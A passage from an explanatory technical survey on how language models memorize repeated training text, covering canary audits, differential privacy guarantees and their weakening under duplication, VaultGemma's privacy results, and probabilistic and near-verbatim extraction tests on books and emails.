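The almost random canaries were the easiest to detect by membership inference. For extraction, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens of a canary and tested whether it could produce the next ten, allowing up to five edits. The moderately odd canaries were the easiest to extract, ahead of completely random tokens, forms filled with invented personal details, and real Enron emails. Completely random tokens were also hard to detect with fewer than 30 copies, so making a canary stranger does not always make it easier to memorize.

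The right canary also depends on what the developer plans to release. Some developers keep the fine-tuned model private and publish only text it generated. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) found that canaries designed for testing a model work less well when only generated text is released. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on such text and found that it favoured the planted canaries and could even complete some of them, though detection was much weaker than with the original model.

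### Secrets that already appear in the prompt

An exact count of copies can still mislead an auditor. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, compares two ways of training a model on the same secret. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to classify questions from bank customers. The canaries included a customer's name and a four-digit code, and the model had to repeat the code in its answer. In one version, the code also appeared in the question. In the other, the researchers redacted it from the question, so the model could get it right only by remembering each customer's code.

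They then tested both models with the code hidden. After 64 copies with a visible code, median exposure was still below 1.2, close to chance. With a hidden code, it reached the maximum of 13.3 by 16 copies. A model that learns from screenshots had a similarly low exposure of 1.4 after 128 copies with a visible code.

This is probably because a model that can copy the code from the question already has a low loss, so training does little to link the code to the customer. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time. An auditor who left the code in the prompt would therefore see the model output it perfectly and might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized it.

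When the researchers disguised the visible code, for example by writing it in binary, exposure was usually between the two extremes. The model could still work out the answer from the question, but this was harder than copying it.

This affects how far the results of Noor and colleagues apply to ordinary records. Their prompts stopped just before the secret, so the model had to remember it. In the 35,000 examples of listing personal details, the details were in the prompt and the model only had to copy them. Those details would probably be much harder to recover than canaries repeated the same number of times. Something similar may happen in pretraining when a document gives a phone number twice, because the model can copy the second occurrence from the first. This is a guess, because the OpenAI experiments covered only fine-tuning.

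Schwarzschild and colleagues also moved the canaries without changing the number of copies. This table shows the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B after eight copies with hidden codes.

| Learning rate | Copies in first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling during training | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The model had less time to forget the later copies when the learning rate was constant, but the last copies barely changed the parameters when the rate was falling. Differences in learning rate might help explain why the earlier pretraining experiments disagreed about whether early or late copies are easier to recall.

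The other canaries in the data also affected exposure. Canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary had four copies, but 13.3, the maximum, when others had many more. Perhaps the model learned from the heavily repeated canaries to link names with codes in general, which made the rarer ones easier to learn. In the main experiment by Noor and colleagues, secrets with five copies were in the same training run as secrets with 50, so the recovery rates at low counts may be higher than they would have been without the 50-copy secrets.

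### From planted secrets to natural text

Real records differ from random canaries in predictability and length, which have opposite effects on how easily a model memorizes them. Natural text is less random, and Pythia memorized it more easily than shuffled words, so random canaries may understate how easily a model memorizes a paragraph. But a paragraph is also longer, so it usually contains more information to memorize. A random nine-digit number contains about 30 bits that the model can get only from memory. A 50-token passage contains 50 bits if a model that has never seen it would give each token a probability of one half, and most prose is harder to predict than that. A model that can recall a canary as short as a phone number may therefore be unable to recite a page of text.

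Another difference is that a canary normally has only identical copies, while real text also appears in altered versions that add to memorization. A passage with ten exact copies on the web may therefore be easier to extract than a canary planted ten times. An auditor could plant altered versions too, but would have to guess how many the real data contains.

Carlini and colleagues ran similar tests on secrets that nobody had planted. They trained small models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. The search program extracted three of ten such numbers. The exposures ranged from 10 to 52, so the models had memorized some real secrets much better than others of much the same kind.

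*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that web data already contains, such as shortened web addresses and the long codes that identify file versions. Anyone can generate new strings in the same format for comparison, so an auditor can test a finished model without planting anything. Evidence from one string is weak. In Pythia-12B, a loss-based test scored 0.59 on strings from The Pile and 0.72 on those from code repositories, where 0.5 is chance. But by combining 100 strings, the researchers identified every dataset that the models had trained on and flagged none of the others. The method can show whether a developer used a dataset, but it does not measure whether the model will output the text around those strings.

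In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested Pythia-6.9B on real personal details. He took 500 documents from The Pile that contained an email address or phone number, prompted the model with the text before that detail, and sampled 32 continuations of each. He also prompted it with unrelated text, to exclude details that it outputs whatever the prompt. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact detail after the original text but not after the unrelated text. The rate was 36% in code and similar material and 12% in prose.

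Some of these cases may not be memorization of that particular document. The model might have worked out a company email address from a person's name and employer, or seen the same address in many other documents, but the result still reveals a risk. In a separate test on The Pile, Maricato tried to tell training documents from others by sampling from the models. This was no better, within the margin of error, than a classifier that used only the documents' wording. An auditor who reported only this average result would not have learned that one of the same models could output dozens of people's contact details.

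## What differential privacy guarantees when data is repeated

An audit shows what one attack recovers from one model, but a better attack may recover more. A developer who trains with differential privacy can prove a limit on what any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about a single training record. This limit is harder to apply to repeated text because a passage with 50 copies occupies 50 records.

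### The definition

Consider two training sets that are identical except that one has an extra record. Training involves randomness, so the same dataset can produce many different models, some more likely than others. Write $M(D)$ for the model that an algorithm produces from dataset $D$. The algorithm is differentially private if the following condition, which Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, sets out for university students, holds for every such pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$, in either order, and for every set $S$ of possible models:

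$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For example, let $S$ be all the models that would complete a customer's name with her real phone number. If epsilon ($\varepsilon$) is 2 and delta ($\delta$) is 0, adding her record makes training at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to produce such a model. If both are 0, adding her record doesn't change the probability of producing any model. Dreben (2026), in *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, writes that privacy researchers usually treat an epsilon of 1 or less as strong, and that many of them criticised the 2020 US census for using about 19.6.

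Delta is a small extra allowance. An algorithm that published each record with probability delta, and otherwise ignored its data, would meet the condition. Developers therefore set delta to about one divided by the number of records, or less. Researchers call the guarantee pure when delta is zero.

Nothing done with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, unless it uses the training data again. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who has the model's parameters, tries a million prompts or gets past a chatbot's refusals. None of the audits described so far covers all of those attackers.

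A developer also has to choose what counts as one record, called the protected unit. It may be a fixed-length sequence of tokens, a document, or everything one person wrote, so two developers can both report an epsilon of 2 and protect very different amounts of text.

### How DP-SGD limits the effect of one record

Most private training uses DP-SGD, the algorithm in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD adds a limit on each example and some random noise:

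1. The program draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each one.
2. It clips every gradient. If the gradient is longer than a chosen length $C$, the program shrinks it to that length and keeps its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the parameters.
5. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, works out how much the repeated updates could reveal about any one record over the whole of training.

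In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), steps 2 to 4 give the noisy average

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

where $B$ is the batch, $z$ is the noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that each example's gradient must be clipped before averaging. Suppose 1,000 examples have gradients of length 1 and one unusual example has a gradient of length 500. The unusual example can account for a third or more of the average, even though the average looks harmless. If each gradient is first clipped to length 1, that example has no more influence than any other, and the noise is large enough to mask it.

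The epsilon that a developer reports is an upper limit, and its value depends on how tight the accounting is. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), the accounting method in the 2016 paper let researchers prove values below 10 for an algorithm that earlier methods could not analyse so tightly, and later work lowered the values again. Each improvement came from a better proof and did not change how much the algorithm leaked.

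Extra epochs raise the reported epsilon because the privacy accountant counts each time training might use a record. Duplicate copies of a text do not raise it, because the accountant treats them as unrelated records. As the fine-tuning experiments showed, clipping does not limit the combined influence of many copies, and noise that masks one copy may not mask them all.

DP-SGD can produce a useful model only because it can learn patterns that many records share. The noise it adds points in a different direction at each step and partly cancels out, while shared patterns keep moving the model's parameters in the same direction. This is how a private model learns grammar. It can also learn a licence notice that appears in thousands of records, because the algorithm doesn't distinguish the notice from any other shared pattern.

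DP-SGD has practical drawbacks. Computing separate gradients is its slowest part, according to *How to DP-fy ML*, and the noise makes models less accurate. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping length, and that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. Presumably the noise first obscures patterns that occur in only a few records.

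### From one copy to many

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but applying it repeatedly gives a limit for several. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an attack recovers a passage when the training data has no copies of it, $p_1$ the probability with one copy, and so on. With pure differential privacy, each extra copy can multiply the probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$:

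$$p_k \le e^{\varepsilon} p_{k-1} \le e^{2\varepsilon} p_{k-2} \le \dots \le e^{k\varepsilon} p_0$$

If a text appears $k$ times in the training data, the guarantee covering all its copies has an epsilon $k$ times as large, a property called group privacy. Because epsilon is in the exponent, the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of copies. At an epsilon of 2, the multiplier $e^{k\epsilon}$ is 7.4 for one copy, about 22,000 for five and 485 million for ten.

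Suppose an attacker gets one guess at a secret nine-digit number drawn at random. If the number is not in the training data, the model contains no information about it, so $p_0$ is one in a billion. The table gives the limits on recovery at a pure epsilon of 2. The last column is for an attacker who already knows five of the nine digits, as someone might with an office phone number.

| Copies | Epsilon for all copies together | Limit with nine unknown digits | Limit with four unknown digits |
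|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in a billion | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 in a million | 30% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 in 100,000 | none |
| 8 | 16 | 0.9% | none |
| 10 | 20 | 49% | none |
| 11 | 22 | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives a probability above 100%, which rules nothing out. The definition also applies to the probability that the attack fails, which gives a slightly tighter limit. With ten copies, the attack must fail at least 51% of the time. An eleventh copy can divide that failure rate by at most 7.4, to about 7%, so the attack can succeed at most about 93% of the time.

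The choice of unit changes $k$. For example, a woman's phone number might occur in ten of her documents, each long enough for the number to fall in two separate training sequences.

| Protected unit | Records containing the number | Epsilon for the number, if it is 2 per record |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 20 | 40 |
| Document | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The guarantee can cover a person as a whole only if the developer knows which documents are hers. If a colleague quotes the number in an email, that email belongs to the colleague's records and adds to the count.

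The count $k$ also has to include near-duplicates that contain the secret, since the argument does not require identical copies. A developer who knows only the number of exact copies therefore does not know how strong the guarantee is for a particular passage. Deduplication complements differential privacy because each copy removed lowers $k$.

### How hard the secret was to guess

The limit on recovery depends on epsilon, the number of copies and how well an attacker could have guessed the secret without the model. Che and colleagues give a general bound for an attacker who can use any number of prompts and any method of generating text, but can make only $m$ final guesses. If $\kappa$ is the best chance of success that $m$ guesses could have had without the model, then under pure differential privacy with a single copy, the chance of extraction is at most $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$.

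They also express the rule through the secret's min-entropy $H$, which measures in bits how unlikely its most probable value is. A value with probability $2^{-30}$ has 30 bits, for instance. To keep the chance of extraction at or below a chosen risk $\tau$, it is enough that

$$H \ge k\varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2 (m/\tau)$$

At an epsilon of 2, each copy uses up about 2.9 bits. A random nine-digit number has 29.9 bits, which keeps the risk below 1% for up to eight copies against one guess, or four copies against 1,000 guesses. A 50-bit passage stays below 1% for up to 15 copies against one guess. A website cookie notice with 1,000 copies would need about 2,900 bits, far more than formulaic text like this is likely to contain.

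Che and colleagues prove that the single-copy limit cannot be tightened without knowing more about the training algorithm. For a secret whose possible values are equally likely, they construct an algorithm that meets the privacy condition and leaks as much as the limit allows. The limit applies to an average over possible secrets and training runs, so it does not guarantee the same protection in every case.

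They count anything the attacker could work out from the rest of the training data as known "without the model". If a public web page in the data gives the same phone number, an attacker who has that page can already guess the number with certainty, so the limit rises to 100%. Differential privacy still restricts what the protected record adds, but it does not protect the number itself.

### A limit on memorization

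Che and colleagues derive a second limit on counterfactual memorization, which is how much including a passage in the training data changes a model's predictions on it. They measure this with a score between 0 and 1, such as the average probability the model assigns to the passage's correct tokens. Including one copy of the passage can raise the average score by at most $(e^\varepsilon - 1)/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$, which is 0.462 when epsilon is 1.

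For two copies, the obvious approach is to double epsilon in the formula, which gives 0.762. Che and colleagues show that no algorithm can reach this, because the guarantee must also hold for the dataset with one copy in between. The numbers work out as follows:

- To rise by 0.762, the score would have to go from 0.119 with no copies to 0.881 with two.
- The first copy can multiply the score by at most $e$, or 2.718, which takes it to 0.324.
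- That leaves the score 0.676 short of 1. The second copy can divide this shortfall by at most $e$, which reduces it to 0.249.
- The score therefore reaches only 0.751, a rise of 0.632.

At an epsilon of 1, the exact limit on the rise in score from two copies is 0.632, whatever the starting score. For any even number of copies $k$, the limit is $1 - e^{-k\varepsilon/2}$, and a similar formula covers odd numbers. The correction is modest, and the guarantee remains weak for heavily repeated text. At an epsilon of 2 and five copies, the exact limit is 0.996, so the score could rise from almost 0 to almost 1.

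For the same five copies and the same epsilon, however, the chance of recovering the nine-digit number in one guess is at most 2 in 100,000. A guarantee can barely limit memorization scores and still strongly limit extraction, because a score can start at 0.002 and has to increase only about 500-fold to reach 1, whereas the chance of a correct guess starts at one in a billion.

These bounds describe the worst case, and models trained with differential privacy can memorize much less than the bounds allow. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m on canaries with up to eight copies. With ordinary training, the memorization score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. With DP-SGD, it stayed within 0.006 of zero, even at an epsilon of 16, where the proof allows almost any score. Noor and colleagues likewise recovered no secrets after private fine-tuning with 50 copies at an epsilon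 of 5, which group privacy raises to 250 for all 50 copies together. A bound too weak to rule out leakage is therefore not evidence that a model leaks, but a developer who wants to claim safety has to rely on tests instead.

### Why memorization and extraction do not bound each other

Differential privacy limits both how reliably an attacker can detect that a passage was in the training data and how reliably they can extract it, but neither of these limits the other. For example, a model might split its probability equally between the correct token and one wrong token at each of 50 positions. If the passage is unpredictable, these probabilities for the correct tokens are far higher than they would be without training on it, so a test based on loss would detect it easily. But an attacker trying to extract the passage would face about $10^{15}$ equally likely continuations, with no way to tell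 which one is real.

Che and colleagues built a small version of this in Pythia-410m, with 256 equally likely continuations. A loss test perfectly distinguished the secret from unseen text. With 16 guesses at each of 16 such secrets, they recovered one, the average expected from random guessing among the 256 continuations. The arrangement is fragile because greedy decoding would return the whole secret if the model gave the correct token even a slightly higher probability than any other at each step. They deliberately trained a model to behave this way, and nobody knows whether ordinary training ever has the same effect.

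Che and colleagues also show the reverse, that a release can pass audits based on loss and still leak the text.

### What an audit can show about epsilon

Auditors derive lower limits on epsilon directly from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose an auditor's test detects half of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of those left out. Ignoring delta, the definition allows the first rate to be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the second, so epsilon must be at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. If the developer claimed an epsilon of 2, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, the proof or the software must contain a mistake.

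The auditor must also account for repetition. If each canary appeared four times, the audit's lower limit of 3.9 would apply to four times epsilon. Epsilon could then be as low as 0.98, so the audit wouldn't disprove the developer's claim. A low result doesn't confirm the claim either, because the true epsilon could be anywhere between the audit's lower limit and the proved upper limit.

An audit based on extraction needs canaries that are hard to guess, because recovering a canary counts against a privacy claim only if the success rate is higher than the claim allows. If the audit makes one guess and succeeds 50% of the time, refuting a claimed epsilon of 2 takes a canary with at least 3.9 bits of min-entropy if it has one copy, and another 2.9 bits for each further copy. A four-digit code cannot refute a claimed epsilon of 10 in this way, because an epsilon that large allows the code to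 be recovered every time.

In a simulation at an epsilon of 1, Che and colleagues recovered an easily guessed canary within four guesses 41% of the time, although the guarantee held. Someone making four guesses without access to the model would have succeeded 36% of the time, and the guarantee allowed a recovery rate of up to 76%. For a canary with 1,024 equally likely values, the recovery rate was 1%.

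An auditor can also misjudge how guessable a canary is. The auditor needs the probability of the most likely value in the set from which the canary was drawn. The probability of the planted value can mislead, because that value may be rare while another in the set is very common. In one set of 240 canaries, Che and colleagues found that using the planted value's probability made 140 look hard enough to guess when they were not. An attacker using only general predictions could reproduce 32% of the canaries that were too easy to guess, but none of 39 that were hard enough.

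Ordinary training text is less useful than canaries for finding a lower bound on epsilon, because nobody knows exactly how guessable the text was or how many times it occurred. Dreben therefore distinguishes canary audits, which can give such a bound, from tests that extract natural text, which give evidence of leakage but no bound.

### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the 13-trillion-token dataset used for Gemma 2. Its privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

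Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences. If training drew on the whole dataset, it used each sequence about four times on average. The epsilon of 2 already accounts for this reuse, but not for copies of a sequence elsewhere in the dataset. *VaultGemma* states that repeated sequences count as separate units, and that the training mixture could contain the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

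If a sequence appears seven times, the epsilon of 2 becomes 14. For a random nine-digit number, this raises the upper limit on the chance of guessing it in one try from about 7 in a billion to 0.12%. Copies on other web pages would raise this limit further.

Delta also grows with the number of copies. The standard conversion, which Che and colleagues use, is

$$\delta_k = \delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

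With VaultGemma's values, $\delta_k$ passes 1 at 13 copies, and from there on this calculation guarantees no protection for any text, however long and unpredictable. The conversion is loose, so a direct analysis of the training run might give a useful limit for somewhat more copies. Outsiders cannot easily do that analysis because Google's public materials leave out details such as the clipping length and the sampling rate, as Dreben found when he tried to document the guarantee.

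Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* says that the model essentially has not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but will generally be able to supply information that many sequences contain. Even a document that appears only once can repeat information across sequences, because the software splits long documents into several. A report with the same contact details at the foot of every page would spread them over many separately protected sequences. The announcement says that protecting each user would be better where developers can match data to people.

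Google's test on about a million training samples detected no exact or approximate memorization, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had shown some. For text sampled in this way, zero matches in a million means the true rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) used as test passages 14,460 sequences that occur at least five times in The Pile, where each 50-token opening has only one continuation. They excluded continuations that repeat themselves or copy the prompt.

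| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10% edit distance, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |

On this frequent text, VaultGemma's exact recall was only about 30% lower than that of the two ordinary models. It still reproduced 4.3% of 75-token continuations exactly. In one case it produced the second half of a file's hash code, a random-looking string that no model could work out from general knowledge.

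Both results are compatible with the proof, which guarantees strong protection for text in one sequence and little or none for text in many. The results are harder to reconcile with each other. If even one in a thousand of Google's samples had resembled the passages that Diwan and colleagues used, Google's test should have found about 76 matches. Either Google's sample contained almost no such text, or some other difference between the tests matters. Google has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right. They also cannot tell how many copies of the Pile passages VaultGemma trained on, or how many of those passages it could have completed without training on them.

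Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts that asked for the contact details of people with common names. Two of the prompts produced details that matched real people. The researchers do not treat this as proof of memorization, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data. The guarantee also does not rule out memorization of details that appear on many pages.

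The guarantee does not cover data added in fine-tuning, as *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) also found.

The privacy also cost a good deal of capability, as Google's model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, acknowledges. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
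| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes the result as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Privacy does not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also used a newer training recipe. The gap is largest on TriviaQA, perhaps because many of its answers occur in too few training sequences for a private model to learn them.

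One drawback of DP-SGD is that it needs large batches. The noise it adds at each step does not grow with the batch, so averaging over more sequences dilutes it. VaultGemma's training averaged over roughly 530 million tokens per update. Google's researchers found that, for a given amount of computation, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Raising epsilon brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computation or data.

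## Extraction tests and how to calibrate them

Developers train most models without differential privacy, so they have no proven limit on what the models will reproduce and must test them instead. The standard test makes one attempt per passage, using greedy decoding, whereas chatbot users usually get sampled output and can ask again.

The *Great Gatsby* passage described earlier failed the standard test only at its last punctuation mark, but a single wrong token can also make the rest of the output diverge from the original. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The model's most probable token was correct at each of the first 36 steps of the continuation, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, and greedy decoding never returned to the original text. Sampling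 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step would still produce the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose that a model outputs a passage with probability $p$ on each attempt. The probability that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability that it succeeds at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

To reach a chosen probability of success $c$, a user needs at least $\ln(1-c)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts.

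| Probability per attempt | Chance within 10 attempts | Chance within 1,000 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | almost 100% | 17 |
| 1% | 10% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | about 300,000 |

This approach is called probabilistic extraction. Running the passage through the model once gives the probability of each correct token, and multiplying these gives $p$, so the tester does not have to generate thousands of outputs. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

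In a test on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of The Pile, Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of the emails under greedy decoding, but 9.04% had some chance of appearing when the model sampled from its top 40 tokens. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The sampling figures are loose upper limits because they include emails that would take an impractical number of attempts to extract.

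The greedy rate can also overstate how much a user will extract in a few attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, a user would need more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate. With a threshold of 99.9% instead of an even chance, the user would need more than 169. A user who makes many attempts can still extract a larger share of the emails than the greedy rate.

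The number of users matters, as does the number of times each one tries. If the right prompt produces a passage 0.1% of the time, someone who tries it once probably won't see the passage. But if a million people each tried it once, about 1,000 would.

The greedy test became less reliable as text was repeated more often. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on phone numbers that occurred different numbers of times in The Pile. Extraction rose with the number of copies under both greedy decoding and repeated sampling, but the gap between the two widened. If this holds for other text, the greedy curves from earlier studies understate how much extra copies help an attacker who samples many times.

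The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate when the researchers accounted for repeated sampling.

With enough attempts, a model might produce an email by luck. To check this, the researchers tested Pythia 2.8B on emails from outside its training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being produced at least once, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails, so luck explains little of the Enron result.

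### Counting near-copies

Llama 1 13B generated the exact *Great Gatsby* passage with a probability of about 14%. Including versions within five token edits raises this to at least 71.6%.

Calculating the exact total is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage. Estimating the total by sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 outputs.

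Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use a cheaper method:

1. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations.
2. It extends each one with the model's 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keeps the best 20.
3. At the last step it keeps all 800, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original.

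This takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. The total is a lower limit because the program may discard some near-copies.

Such a narrow search can work because a probable continuation must consist mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. A token that is not top-ranked has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would bring the probability of the whole continuation below 0.1%, even if every other token had a probability of 1. In any single 50-token continuation with a probability above 0.1%, therefore, at most nine tokens are not top-ranked.

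The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles that it had trained on.

| Test | Exact matches | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing for both sampling and small differences made the extraction rate about four times the standard figure. The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 newer articles that the model could not have seen.

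For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the method found 4,324 extractable sequences, many of them overlapping. An exact test would have missed 1,606 of these, including 1,289 where the exact text could not appear under top-40 sampling. In one case, the model's version differed from the original only by a space after a dash, and the model produced that version 77.7% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, the exact test would have missed only 76 sequences.

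Cooper and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned from several editions of the novel. If so, an auditor who checks outputs against a single edition could miss text that the model memorized from another.

### Two hundred books

Overall extraction rates do not show which works a model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that is part of The Pile and that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers chose 100 at random. The other 100 included famous titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

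They used a sliding window:

1. Take 100 tokens from the start of the book, and use the first 50 as the prompt.
2. Calculate the probability that the model will continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, and count them as extracted if it is at least 0.1%.
3. Move forward ten characters and repeat. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping sequences.
4. Calculate the book's coverage, which is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

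The small steps help because recall can depend heavily on where the prompt begins, as the pretraining experiments with long book extracts found.

The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. It shows coverage at two stricter thresholds.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
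| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Harry Potter was about 96.3%. Yet when the researchers tested the same model on random passages from thousands of Books3 titles, they could extract only about 0.6%. That average would result if the model had memorized 0.6% of every book, or if it had memorized about 1,200 books completely and nothing from the rest. A book's author wants to know which is closer to the truth, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

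Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B, but many had more than 10%. Coverage also differed a lot between models of similar size. For Paulo Coelho's bestselling novel *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek 67B.

A model with high coverage may still be unable to recite a book from beginning to end, because each window starts with a prompt from the real text. To test this with Harry Potter, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using beam search, described above. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so their program added the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case.

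The study did not count how many copies of each book the models had trained on. The researchers expected popular books to be memorized more, partly because other sources repeat their text, and the results fit that expectation. They also found more direct signs of repetition:

- The seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations, which the researchers confirmed were widely copied online.
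- Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All were widely copied quotations, including a Bible passage and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

Predictable prose probably doesn't explain why models memorize whole books, since James Joyce's *Ulysses* was among the books that the largest Llama 3 models had memorized mostly or completely. But a book's fame is a poor measure of how many copies were in the training data. The study doesn't show how many copies it took for Llama 3.1 70B to memorize Harry Potter, or why Llama 1 65B, which also trained on Books3, memorized so much less. The newer model may have trained on more copies from the web, or its training may have differed in other ways.

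### Comparing with text the model has never seen

The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. In a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, no continuation reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. A lower threshold would therefore detect more memorization, but a tester needs a principled way to choose one.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues propose that a model giving high probability to a text is evidence of memorization only if the model rarely gives such a high probability to similar text it has never seen. Cooper also worked on the other three studies in this section, so these methods have come largely from one circle of researchers.

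When asked to repeat a passage, the chat version of OLMo 2 32B did so correctly for 70.1% of passages from its training data, but also for 70.6% of newer passages.

A more serious method has the same weakness. It uses an automated search to find a prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter. With a slightly modified success rule, this worked on Llama 2 13B for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method cannot show that it did.

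The researchers' solution is a matched comparison with a conformal threshold, which limits how often the test will wrongly flag unseen text:

1. Collect $N$ control passages that the model cannot have trained on. They should resemble the passages being tested in source, length and format.
2. Score all the passages in the same way, for example by the probability of the exact continuation.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$ and calculate $K = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
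4. Use the $K$-th highest control score as the threshold. Claim that a passage is memorized only if it scores higher.

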